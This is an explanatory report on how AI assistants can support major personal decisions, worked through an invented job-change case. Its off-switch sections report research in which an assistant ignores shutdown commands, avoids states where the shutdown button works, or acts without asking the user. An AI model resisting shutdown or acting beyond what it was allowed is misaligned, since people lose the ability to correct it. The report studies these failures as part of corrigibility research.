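# How AI systems can help people make major decisions when their preferences are uncertain and changing

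## The task and the ideas it rests on

Suppose a person asks an AI assistant whether she should change jobs. To give useful advice, the assistant has to know what each job pays, how long the hours are, what retraining would cost, and how likely the new employer is to be in business in five years. It can look up or estimate much of this. It also has to know her preferences. How much salary would she give up for a free evening? Would she accept two dull years in exchange for more interesting work later? When she says that money doesn't matter much to her, does she mean that she already has enough, or that she would take a pay cut? The assistant can't look up the answers, and she may not know them either. Her answers may change from day to day, and the job she takes may change what she wants.

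The same problem comes up when people choose a medical treatment or a place to live. Decision analysts, psychologists and computer scientists have worked on it for decades and share a fairly stable vocabulary, though several of the terms have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech.

### Terms

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, such as keeping her job over taking a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are subjective because they belong to a person, so "she prefers the old job" is a different claim from "the old job is better". A value is a lasting concern, such as family or independence, that gives a person reasons for preferences. Someone can hold the same value for decades while her preferences change with every new set of options.

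A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Economists once thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure that determined people's preferences. The modern theory starts from the preferences and constructs the numbers to fit them.

Numbers constructed in this way have no natural unit. If an assistant knows only that someone ranks staying above moving and moving above retraining, then 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent her ranking equally well. Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani (2014), in *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that such numbers represent only the order, and that reading them as amounts requires further information about the size of the differences. The classic way to get this information is to ask about gambles. The assistant assigns a utility of 1 to the best possible outcome and 0 to the worst. If a person is indifferent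 between keeping her job for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, then keeping her job has a utility of 0.7.

Gambles matter for a second reason, which is that most real options lead to uncertain results. Expected utility deals with this by averaging. The expected utility of a decision *d* is

EU(*d*) = Σ Pr(*s* | *d*) × *u*(*s*)

where *s* runs over the possible outcomes, Pr(*s* | *d*) is the probability of *s* if the person chooses *d*, and *u*(*s*) is the utility of *s*. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, trace the modern form of the idea to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1947 set out axioms for preferences among gambles. Anyone who accepts the axioms should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

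An assistant is usually also uncertain about *u* itself. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) treats this uncertainty the same way, by assigning a probability to each utility function the user might have and averaging over those functions too. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of step-by-step choice by an agent that cannot see the true state of things. Here, the hidden state is the user's utility function.

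Preference elicitation means finding out what a person prefers by asking questions or observing choices. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) explains why it is harder than collecting probabilities. An analyst can get probabilities from experts or from data and use them for everyone, but has to ask each new person about her utilities. People find the questions difficult, and a significant share give inconsistent answers even after training. Different ways of asking also produce very different results for the same person.

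The last term, decision hierarchy, has no settled definition. Here it means which parts of a decision the person makes, which parts the system makes, and who has the final say when they disagree. An assistant that lists job openings and leaves the rest to its user has a different decision hierarchy from one that submits applications in the user's name.

### Ana's choice

Ana and all the numbers in her case are invented. She can stay in her present job, move to a better-paid one that leaves little time for her family, or retrain for work that would interest her more. Each option gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of the three concerns that matter to her.

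| Option | Income | Family time | Interesting work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Move | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Retrain | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The assistant is uncertain how much weight Ana gives each concern, so it considers three possibilities. She may be family-centred (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), interest-centred (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) or income-centred (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), with the weights in the same order as the columns. Based on what she has said so far, the assistant assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to these possibilities. An option's utility is the weighted sum of its scores. For a family-centred Ana, staying has a utility of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.68. The other figures are calculated the same way.

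| Ana's weights | Probability | Stay | Move | Retrain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family-centred | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Interest-centred | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Income-centred | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Expected utility | | 0.544 | 0.568 | 0.604 |

Each option is best under some set of weights, so the assistant cannot discard any. Retraining has the highest expected utility, at 0.4 × 0.58 + 0.4 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.604. Because the calculation is linear, the assistant can instead average the utility functions first and treat the average as if it were Ana's real one, a shortcut that Chajewska and colleagues use in their system. Her average weights are 0.28 for income and 0.36 for each of the other two concerns, which again gives retraining an expected utility of 0.604.

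None of the three possible Anas has those average weights. Retraining is the best choice only for the interest-centred Ana, and the assistant considers it less than 50% likely that she is the real one. Retraining ranks first on average because it is also the second-best option for the family-centred Ana, with only 0.10 less utility than her best. For the income-centred Ana, it is the worst of the three options, with half the utility of moving.

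Retraining's lead is also fragile. If the assistant raises the probability that Ana is income-centred from 0.2 to above about 0.27, and divides the remainder equally between the other two possibilities, moving overtakes retraining. One remark from Ana about her mortgage could cause that change, so the ranking could depend on whether the assistant read the remark correctly.

Averaging across utility functions makes sense only if the functions share a scale. Boutilier concedes in a footnote that the average depends on "calibration assumptions", and suggests that the "disquieted reader" think of utility as money. That helps little when someone is weighing a salary against evenings at home. If each row of Ana's table is rescaled so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0, every row keeps its order and the relative size of its gaps, so the table still represents each of the three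 possible Anas accurately. But the expected utilities become 0.633 for retraining, 0.453 for staying and 0.413 for moving. Retraining still leads, but staying now ranks above moving, which reverses their original order. The original figures avoid this problem only by assuming a common scale, because the weights in each row add up to 1 and all the rows use the same scores.

Whether Ana ought to do what the calculation favours is a separate question. Smith and von Winterfeldt distinguish normative theories of how a rational person would choose, descriptive theories of how people do choose, and prescriptive work, which uses normative theories and takes account of descriptive ones to help people choose better. Advice to Ana is prescriptive. Expected utility is a normative theory, and sensible people sometimes choose against it. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a set of gambles over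 which many people's preferences violate the theory's axioms. One of those people was Leonard Savage, the statistician who had just extended the theory to cover personal probabilities. Savage held that someone in this position has to reflect and decide whether to keep their first impression or accept what the theory implies. He accepted the theory's answer after finding another way to look at Allais's problem.

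On that view, the figure of 0.604 gives Ana a reason to reconsider retraining. If she still recoils from it after doing so, most likely one of the scores or weights is wrong, or the table leaves out something she cares about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises a stronger objection. It draws on arguments that rational agents need not comply with expected utility theory, and adds that the theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. Someone persuaded by this can still use Ana's table to see which of her concerns conflict, but will rely much less on the bottom row.

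### Subjective, complex and changing

Three features of preferences make Ana's case hard, and they call for different remedies.

Preferences are subjective. An assistant can check what a job pays, but no outside fact makes 0.6 the correct weight for family time. Chajewska and colleagues report that clinicians often ignored this and used a single "universal" utility function for all patients. One result was that they recommended prenatal testing to every woman over 35, even though the tests carry a risk of miscarriage. When the researchers analysed the decision, they found that the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about that risk and about having a child with Down's syndrome, so the uniform advice was wrong for many of the women who received it.

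Ana can still be mistaken about her own preferences. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that preferences in economics are and should be *total* evaluations, which take in every consideration the person judges relevant. Erik Angner and Francesco Guala, among others, have challenged his account. If Hausman is right, "I'd love to earn more" is only a partial evaluation, about income alone, and Ana has to combine it with what she thinks about family and interest before she has a preference about moving. She can combine them incorrectly, forget a concern, or misjudge how many evenings the new job would take. An assistant can help her avoid these mistakes without claiming to know better than she does what matters.

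The combining is hard because preferences are also complex. Ana's case, with three concerns and three options, is about as small as a realistic case can be. The prenatal model of Chajewska and colleagues has five attributes. Even after they removed impossible and very rare combinations, more than 70 outcomes remained, which is too many to cover one by one in an interview.

A person's preferences may also have gaps that no interview can fill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often have no complete ranking of their options and, when they choose one thing out of five, often don't need one. Some gaps close with a little thought or information. Others could close in several ways, and nothing about the person determines which. Some may never close, because the person cannot weigh the advantages of the two options against each other. The encyclopedia's example is someone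 who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids of Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. A weighted sum assumes that Ana has no gaps of this last sort, which may be true for salary and commuting time but is a stronger assumption for salary and years with one's children.

Finally, preferences change. Boutilier's model assumes that the user's utility function never changes and that questions reveal information about it without altering it. This is reasonable for a ten-minute session about which camera to buy, but much less so over the years in which Ana would retrain and start a new career. The probabilities in her table could then represent quite different situations, and the assistant should act differently in each even though the arithmetic is the same. Perhaps Ana knows she is family-centred and the assistant has yet to find out, in which case a few good questions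 will settle the matter. Perhaps she hasn't made up her mind, and a question will prompt her to form a view. Or perhaps she is family-centred now and would become interest-centred after two years of study. More questions about her present weights would not resolve that conflict, because somebody has to decide whether the choice should serve her present preferences or her future ones.

### From decision analysis to chat assistants

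Ronald Howard of Stanford introduced the term "decision analysis" in 1966, and Howard Raiffa of Harvard published an influential introductory textbook under that name in 1968. Raiffa had tried a rough version in 1957, when he could not decide whether to leave Columbia for Harvard. He and his wife compared the two on 10 objectives, and Harvard won easily, he recalled in *Decision Analysis* (2002). He and his student Ralph Keeney later helped to develop multi-attribute utility theory, which underlies weighted concerns like Ana's. In those years a human analyst asked the questions. By 2000 Chajewska and colleagues had an algorithm that started from the known utilities of similar people, picked each question itself, and stopped when the expected loss from a wrong recommendation was small enough. Two years later Boutilier extended the approach to planning whole sequences of questions. Language-model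 assistants now help people with decisions through ordinary conversation, usually with no explicit utility function behind the advice. Many people use them this way. In a Harris Poll survey of 2,131 US adults reported by Ruth AI (2026), a company that sells AI career advice, 45% said they had asked an AI system for career or work advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that requests for personal guidance of all kinds made up roughly 6% of sampled conversations.

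## Deciding who decides what

On the assistant's current estimates, retraining is Ana's best option, with an expected utility of 0.604. The assistant could now only show her the table, recommend retraining, fill in the application and wait for her approval, or enrol her and tell her afterwards. Each of these is a different decision hierarchy. The choice between them depends on who knows more about each part of the decision, how often each party is wrong, and how much harm a mistake would do.

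### Splitting the decision into stages

A decision like Ana's involves at least six pieces of work, and the same party doesn't have to do all of them.

| Stage | In Ana's case | A reasonable starting point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framing | Is this about which job to take, or about getting more time and money by any route? | Ana, with suggestions from the assistant |
| Finding options | Stay, move, retrain, or a part-time version of one of these | The assistant searches; Ana adds and removes options |
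| Predicting outcomes | Pay, hours, chance of finishing the course | The assistant; Ana corrects what she knows first-hand |
| Weighing | How much income an evening with her family is worth | Ana |
| Choosing | Picking one option | Ana |
| Carrying out | Applying, resigning, enrolling | The assistant drafts; Ana approves anything hard to undo |

Leaving the final choice to Ana gives her only limited protection. Suppose the assistant finds the options alone and leaves out retraining. An interest-centred Ana will then choose to move, which has a utility of 0.60 for her, and will have no way of noticing that she missed retraining, which has a utility of 0.74. A bad forecast of her working hours could also lead her to choose a worse option. She therefore needs some say in the early stages too, even if she can only ask what the assistant left out and why.

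Engineers have graded such arrangements for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment by remote control. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At successively higher levels, the machine offers options, recommends one, acts if the person approves, or acts unless the person objects in time. At the highest level, it decides and acts without consulting anyone.

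A single level describes Ana's assistant badly, because the assistant might search for vacancies entirely on its own but never choose one. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens extended the scale across four types of function, according to *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026). These are roughly gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each function gets its own level, so a designer can automate the search heavily and the selection hardly at all. The four functions suit a control room, where everyone agrees on what a good outcome is, but they don't treat framing or weighing as separate functions, and those are the stages where Ana's values matter most.

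Recent schemes for AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions) mostly start from the person's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five roles. As an *operator*, Ana would run her own job search and ask the agent for help with particular tasks. As a *collaborator*, she would share the work with it and could take over any part. As a *consultant*, she would give feedback and preferences while the agent planned and did the work. As an *approver*, she would hear from it only when it got stuck or needed her consent to something consequential. As an *observer*, she could only read its logs and use an emergency off switch.

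Whether a user acts as a consultant or an approver matters a great deal for personal decisions. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent writing a report asks an approver to confirm the format it has picked, but might ask a consultant what she wants from the report. If Ana were an approver, the agent would ask, "Shall I enrol you in this course?" If she were a consultant, it would ask, "What would you want from a course?" She can turn down a course either way, but only the second question lets her values shape the proposal. Feng and colleagues recommend the approver role for work with many low-stakes decisions, but warn that a disengaged user may approve whatever the agent sends her without scrutiny.

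Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey that compares several scales, reports that Morris and colleagues (2023) instead expect higher levels of autonomy to arrive as capabilities progress. Their scale also has a "consultant" level, but the consultant is the AI, which the person calls on, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale it is the person. Feng and colleagues seem right to separate autonomy from capability, at least for advice. Better salary forecasts give Ana a reason to let the assistant do more of the forecasting, but they don't show that it has learned how much she minds missing dinner with her children.

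Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by running it on a task without help, then adding user involvement until it passes a set success threshold. This requires someone who can score success, and nobody can score Ana's choice of career at the time she makes it. The method can therefore be used to grade her assistant's searching and form-filling, but not its judgement about her life.

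### More than one principal

Ana may not be the only principal. A developer trained the assistant, and a recruitment firm that earns commission on placements might have deployed it. When their wishes conflict, the natural order of priority is the developer first, because it is answerable for the system's behaviour towards everyone, then the firm, then the user. Applied strictly, this order would let the firm tell the assistant to hide the retraining option, which earns the firm nothing. A ranking that Ana could reasonably accept has to bar the firm from using the assistant against her in this way. The firm may still narrow the service, for instance by restricting it to jobs in one industry, as long as Ana can find out that it has done so.

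Risk is a good test case for whose judgment should prevail, because sensible people differ about how much of it to take. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a meal at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a meal at a dull one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and are sure of getting one at the dull restaurant. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate prefers the certain meal. An assistant that knew Kate's utilities and probabilities and maximised expected utility would wrongly send her to the fashionable restaurant, because it would ignore her aversion to risk.

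Clatterbuck and colleagues take from the philosopher Thoma three views of how someone should make risky choices for another person: they must adopt that person's attitude to risk, they must follow some external standard, or they may use any reasonable attitude, including their own. These views lead to two designs. A *proxy agent* copies its user's attitude, while an *off-the-shelf tool* has an attitude set by its developer, and the user picks from a range of such tools. The second design is modeled on investment menus. A menu published by the broker Charles Schwab shows a conservative portfolio turning $10,000 into $389,519 between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%, and an aggressive one reaching $892,028, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. The client chooses, but the experts have already excluded all-stock and all-bond portfolios.

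The better design depends partly on why attitudes to risk matter. Suppose a cautious client learns that her adviser gambled her pension and won. If caution was only her strategy for getting money, she has lost nothing. If she minds people taking risks with her savings, the adviser has wronged her even though she is richer. The first view is somewhat plausible for investments, but much less so for Ana, who would have to live through two uncertain years of retraining however they turned out. Her assistant should therefore treat her attitude to risk as part of weighing her options and leave it to her. Copying her attitude still isn't straightforward because, as Clatterbuck and colleagues point out, someone can be cautious both about each investment and about being poor in old age, and the two call for different portfolios.

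European law sets some limits on these arrangements. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants, to be designed so that human overseers can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. Both laws would help Ana if an employer's software rejected her application. They would help her much less with an assistant that advises her, because the decision is formally hers even if she accepts the advice without reading it.

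### When delegating pays

Ana might want to delegate anyway. People often hand decisions to doctors and financial advisers, knowing that the adviser's interests differ from theirs. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when this is rational. They compare the agent's accuracy (how well its beliefs fit the facts), alignment (how close its objectives are to the principal's) and reach (which options and problems it has access to).

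Their simplest example is about accuracy alone. The world is in state *a* or state *b*, and the principal thinks each is 50% likely. One option is worth 1 in *a* and −1 in *b*, and the other is worth the reverse. If she chooses for herself, she expects 0 from either. The agent shares her values and has better information. When the state is *a*, it assigns *a* a probability of 0.8; when the state is *b*, it assigns *b* a probability of 0.9. The agent only needs to give the true state a probability above 50% to pick the right option, so it chooses correctly in both states, and delegating is worth 1.

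If the principal instead wants to delegate *every* decision, then even when she and the agent share values, she needs what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust: whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must expect that too. If their values may differ, the condition is stricter, and she must agree with the agent's ranking of any two acts once she learns its beliefs and utilities. When the set of possible acts is rich enough, any disagreement means that in at least one of the decisions she has delegated, the agent would choose an act she would reject.

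Delegating one kind of decision requires much less, because misalignment matters only if it changes the assistant's choice among the available options. Ana's table gives an example. Suppose she is family-centred and her assistant has the income-centred weights. If it chooses for her between staying and retraining, it picks staying, as she would have, so its wrong values do no harm. If the better-paid job is also an option, it picks that, which leaves her with a utility of 0.44 when she could have had 0.68.

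An agent's mistaken beliefs can be similarly harmless. In another of the paper's examples, a badly underconfident agent gives a 60% chance of rain when rain is certain and 40% when rain is impossible. The principal starts at 50% and will be offered a bet on rain at a price she doesn't know yet. Whatever the price turns out to be, she does at least as well by delegating the decision as by making it herself. But if she could see the agent's forecast of 60%, she would know that rain was certain. At a price of 0.9 for a payout of 1, she would then take the bet, while the agent would turn it down. So she can disagree with an agent about particular bets and still be right to let it handle all bets of that kind.

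An agent's reach, meaning the options it has access to, can matter more than its beliefs or values. Herrmann and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob, who have identical beliefs and values. Alice has access to three boxes with random payoffs, and Bob has access to the same three and two better ones. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages about 0.67 per box and Bob 1.9, so she would gain by delegating to him even if he charged her 1 each time. An assistant that knows about vacancies Ana would never find has this kind of advantage. Reach can also hurt, because an agent with more options has more bad ones, including manipulation, which Herrmann and colleagues mention.

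The numbers in one of the paper's examples don't support its conclusion. A box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. Alice can pay $50 to let Bob decide whether to open it, and Bob learns one amount that the box does not contain. The paper concludes that she should delegate. Yet even if Bob shared her values exactly, his clue would be worth only about $29 to her on average, less than the fee, because opening the box has a positive expected value only when the clue rules out the $400 loss. The general argument doesn't depend on this example, but the error shows how easily a calculation about delegation can go wrong, even when the numbers are simple and known to everyone.

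The theory assumes that the principal knows her own utility function and is unsure about the agent's. But Ana is unsure about her own, so she can't check the assistant's weights against hers. This is a reason to delegate by stage. Searching and forecasting depend mostly on accuracy and reach, and a small error in the weights does little harm there. Weighing the options depends almost entirely on alignment, which neither Ana nor the assistant can yet measure.

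### The off-switch game

Delegation theory addresses when Ana should leave a decision to the assistant. Researchers use assistance games to study the reverse question of when an assistant should leave a decision to the person. In these games, a person and a machine both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but the machine has incomplete information about what they are.

The best-known example is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off means doing nothing, which is worth 0.

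Suppose an act is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it defers to the person and she never makes mistakes, she allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot's goal is to maximize the value to her, so it lets her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the act could be either good or bad based on what the robot knows.

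The argument depends on the robot treating the person's answer as evidence about the act's value. If the robot assumed that the off switch was pressed at random, it would gain nothing by waiting. A robot that was certain of the act's value would also have nothing to learn from her, and would defer only if it assumed she never made mistakes.

People do make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer at a rate *e*, she allows a good act with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, and deferring is worth

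0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

If the person errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5, far more than the 2 from acting. The two are equal at an error rate of 40%, and above that the robot does better by acting on its own. When gains and losses are the same size, the break-even error rate always equals the probability that the act is bad. A robot that is 90% sure of its proposal should defer only to someone who errs less than 10% of the time. So as an assistant becomes more confident, it needs a more reliable person to justify asking. If its confidence is misplaced, it will stop asking when it most needs correction.

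Lopsided stakes can lower the threshold much further. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth only 40.5 even if Alice always answers correctly. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, Rob does better to book without asking. Alice could mislead him by mumbling, by being polite, or by deceiving herself about what she likes.

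Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of error, in which people slip up mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the act's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the act, π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the act gets better for her, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's sensitivity to what is good for her. The second is what is lost when she overrules a robot that has good reason to expect a particular result. A designer could make the robot defer more by artificially increasing its uncertainty, but the analysis also shows that this makes the robot less useful to her, especially when it has many actions to choose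 from. The paper's example of where deference should end is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which the toddler should not be able to switch off.

In Ana's case, the assistant ranks retraining highest, and she keeps her present job if she refuses. If the assistant could enrol her directly, her average would be 0.604, as before. Suppose instead that it proposes retraining and Ana knows her own preferences. The interest-centred Ana accepts and gets 0.74, while the family-centred and income-centred Anas refuse and keep 0.68 and 0.48. The average rises to 0.664. The income-centred Ana would have got 0.76 by moving, but a veto only lets her refuse retraining. To do better, she needs a part in the earlier stages, or the assistant needs to ask her a question before it proposes anything.

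The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption and find that an assistant should sometimes act alone even when the person is perfectly rational. In their example, someone wants to delete files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

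| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and blocking it on 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking, since that loses at most 1, and waits only when the code is modern.

The remedy is to share information. Garber and colleagues prove that if one party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone with no loss. This supports having Ana's assistant tell her what it knows about the course and the job market, then let her choose. It would be much harder for her to tell the assistant everything she knows about her family. Partial communication is less reliable, though. Garber and colleagues show that a limited channel can make the best assistant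 defer less, and so can giving the person more information. They also assume that giving feedback is no burden. If an assistant asked Ana to approve every email, she would soon lose patience, and she would probably make more mistakes with each request.

### How people and AI systems do together

Whether a person's review improves a decision is partly an empirical question. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) draws on several meta-analyses, including Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), and reports that people with AI assistance typically do better than people alone. Few studies, however, find that a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone.

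Both findings can hold in the same experiment. Suppose a person gets 70% of cases right, a system gets 85%, and the two together get 80%. The help adds 10 points to the person's accuracy, but if only accuracy mattered, it would be better to let the system decide alone, because the person overrules it too often when it is right. In the off-switch game, this means the person's error rate is above the break-even point.

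The 2024 analysis covers systems that are now old. Stronger systems offer people more help, but they also raise the standard that a person and system together have to beat, so better systems won't necessarily close the gap. Turchi and colleagues, writing in May 2026, still describe real synergy as uncommon, partly because most tools only let people validate a recommendation, override it or defer to it. They would like designers to consider other arrangements, such as a system that questions a person's assumptions or criticises a plan she has already made.

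This evidence applies more to some stages of Ana's decision than to others. Experimenters need a standard of correctness to judge whether a person, an AI system or the two together did best. Such a standard exists for forecasting whether a company will survive five years, and the findings there suggest that Ana should be slow to overrule a system with a better record than hers. When she weighs income against family time, her judgment can't be compared with the assistant's own, because the assistant can get the weights only from her. A poor record of human–AI teams in forecasting therefore does not justify letting the assistant decide what she cares about, although some users ask it to do so unprompted.

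### When the model of the person is wrong

The assistant defers because it expects to learn from the person's answer. But what it learns depends on its model of her, so if that model is wrong, the assistant can lose its reason to defer.

Suppose the developer made a mistake and Ana's assistant gives no probability to her being family-centred. It splits all the probability between the other two possibilities in the old proportion, two to one, and moving now scores best at about 0.653. If Ana is in fact family-centred, moving is the worst of the three options for her, and she says no. But under both possibilities in the assistant's model, she prefers moving to staying. The assistant can explain her refusal only as a slip, so neither this refusal nor a second one gives it a reason to change its recommendation.

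In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built a game to show how much harm this can do. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's reward function, and the robot doesn't know this is possible. In half of those cases, the error makes the robot pursue something that makes the person lose 50, and it ignores any instruction to stop because it calculates that stopping would be a loss. That 5% chance lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. Since the person can never win more than 2, no strategy makes the game worth playing for her. Adding a shutdown button that the robot is free to ignore doesn't change this result.

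One reply is that Ana's assistant was too certain. If it had given even a small probability to her being family-centred, her refusal would have raised that probability. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports this by proving that a robot dealing with a person of limited rationality keeps its off switch working only if it is uncertain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the model must also allow for incomplete preferences. On that view, an assistant that assumes Ana has one precise utility function models her wrongly from the start, because "no" might mean that she can't compare the options.

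Uncertainty helps, but Carey argues that a designer would have to include uncertainty about everything that could matter, which no one can compute. The formal guarantees also rest on strong assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will respect shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the person never requests an unneeded shutdown. Ana is bound to turn down a good suggestion eventually, which would be the equivalent of an unneeded shutdown request.

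Another reply accepts the result. If people err, an assistant that always obeyed them would serve them badly, so some refusals to defer are correct. Neth agrees that Rob can be acting rationally when he books without asking, but objects that this depends on Rob's prior beliefs being sensible. The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly. The machine would defer to people and find out what they wanted. Once people can send misleading signals, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth also separates deferring from learning. An assistant may learn from Ana's answer and still go ahead without her approval. That would be an annoyance with a hotel booking, but she might never be able to undo a resignation letter.

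Carey's remedy is to give the assistant no choice about shutting down. If the robot in his game is hard-coded to shut down on command, regardless of what it calculates to be best, the person can again find a winning strategy, worth 0.9. The guarantee then depends on one small component that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole model of human preferences. In a further version of the game, though, the robot can avoid the states in which the button works, and the losses return. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown also fails, because it then shuts itself down when nothing is wrong.

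The same reasoning applies to a decision hierarchy that exists only as instructions. "Always ask Ana before applying for anything" works as long as the assistant interprets the rule as she does, recognises when it is about to make an application, and never concludes that her interests justify an exception. Feng and colleagues list the second condition, knowing which actions are consequential enough to need approval, as an open problem. Restricting what the assistant can do doesn't depend on any of these conditions. If it can draft Ana's resignation but has no access to the account that would send it, she still decides whether to send it, even when the assistant's model of her is wrong.

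## Choosing how to describe what a person values

An assistant that can't send Ana's resignation letter can still advise her badly if it records her values in a form that leaves out something she cares about. So far, this report has used a table of weights. The main alternatives differ in what they assume, how much work they require from her, and what they leave out.

| Form | What it assumes | What it costs to obtain | What it cannot express |
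| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | Each concern counts the same, whatever happens on the others | A score for each option on each concern, and one weight per concern | "I only want a garden if I move" |
| Utilities with interactions | The assistant knows which concerns affect each other | Questions about combinations, which multiply quickly | Options she can't compare; her reasons |
| Conditional rankings | She can rank one feature at a time with the rest held fixed | Short everyday statements, one for each condition that matters | How much of one thing she would give up for another |
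| Learned reward function | Her choices roughly follow her preferences | No interview, but many recorded choices | Why she chose as she did |
| Written statement | The assistant reads the words as she meant them | A few minutes of writing or conversation | Exact trade-offs |

### When adding up works

The weighted sum behind Ana's table is

U(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is what option *x* offers on concern *i*, *u*ᵢ turns that into a score, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of the concern. Pigozzi and colleagues list the conditions for adding scores in this way. The scores have to measure amounts and not just order, they have to share a common scale, and the concerns have to be preferentially independent. They warn that real preferences don't naturally meet these conditions.

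Preferential independence means that Ana's ranking on one concern stays the same whatever she gets on the others. If *x* and *x*′ are two levels of one concern, and *y* and *y*′ are two settings of all the others, then

(*x*, *y*) ≽ (*x*′, *y*) if and only if (*x*, *y*′) ≽ (*x*′, *y*′)

where ≽ means "at least as good as".

Suppose the better-paid job is outside the city. Ana says, "If I move, I want a garden." She also says that if she stays, she would rather have a flat without one, because there is a park next door and she has no time for weeding. In a weighted sum, location adds the same amount to a home's score whether or not it has a garden, so it cancels out when the assistant compares two homes in the same place. A garden would therefore have to score higher than no garden to fit her first statement and lower to fit her second, so no choice of weights fits both.

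The condition is stricter when choices involve risk. Suppose Ana's income and family time can each turn out well (score 1) or badly (score 0). One gamble gives her an even chance of both turning out well or both turning out badly. Another gives her an even chance that only her income or only her family time turns out well. A weighted sum gives both gambles the same expected utility, half the combined weight of the two concerns, whatever the weights are. But Ana could sensibly prefer the second gamble because it guarantees that one of the two turns out well.

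Adding an interaction term solves this. With *i* for the income score and *t* for the time score, let

U = 0.7*i* + 0.7*t* − 0.4*it*

Having both is worth 1, having only one is worth 0.7, and having neither is worth 0. The first gamble is now worth 0.5 and the second 0.7. But somebody has to find the −0.4, and ten concerns have 45 pairs that might interact. Pigozzi and colleagues describe a compromise called generalised additive independence, in which the assistant sorts the concerns into small groups, allows any interaction within a group, and adds up the groups' values. For Ana, location and garden could form one group and income another. She would then answer questions about four combinations of location and garden, but none about how gardens interact with her salary.

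### A weight needs a range

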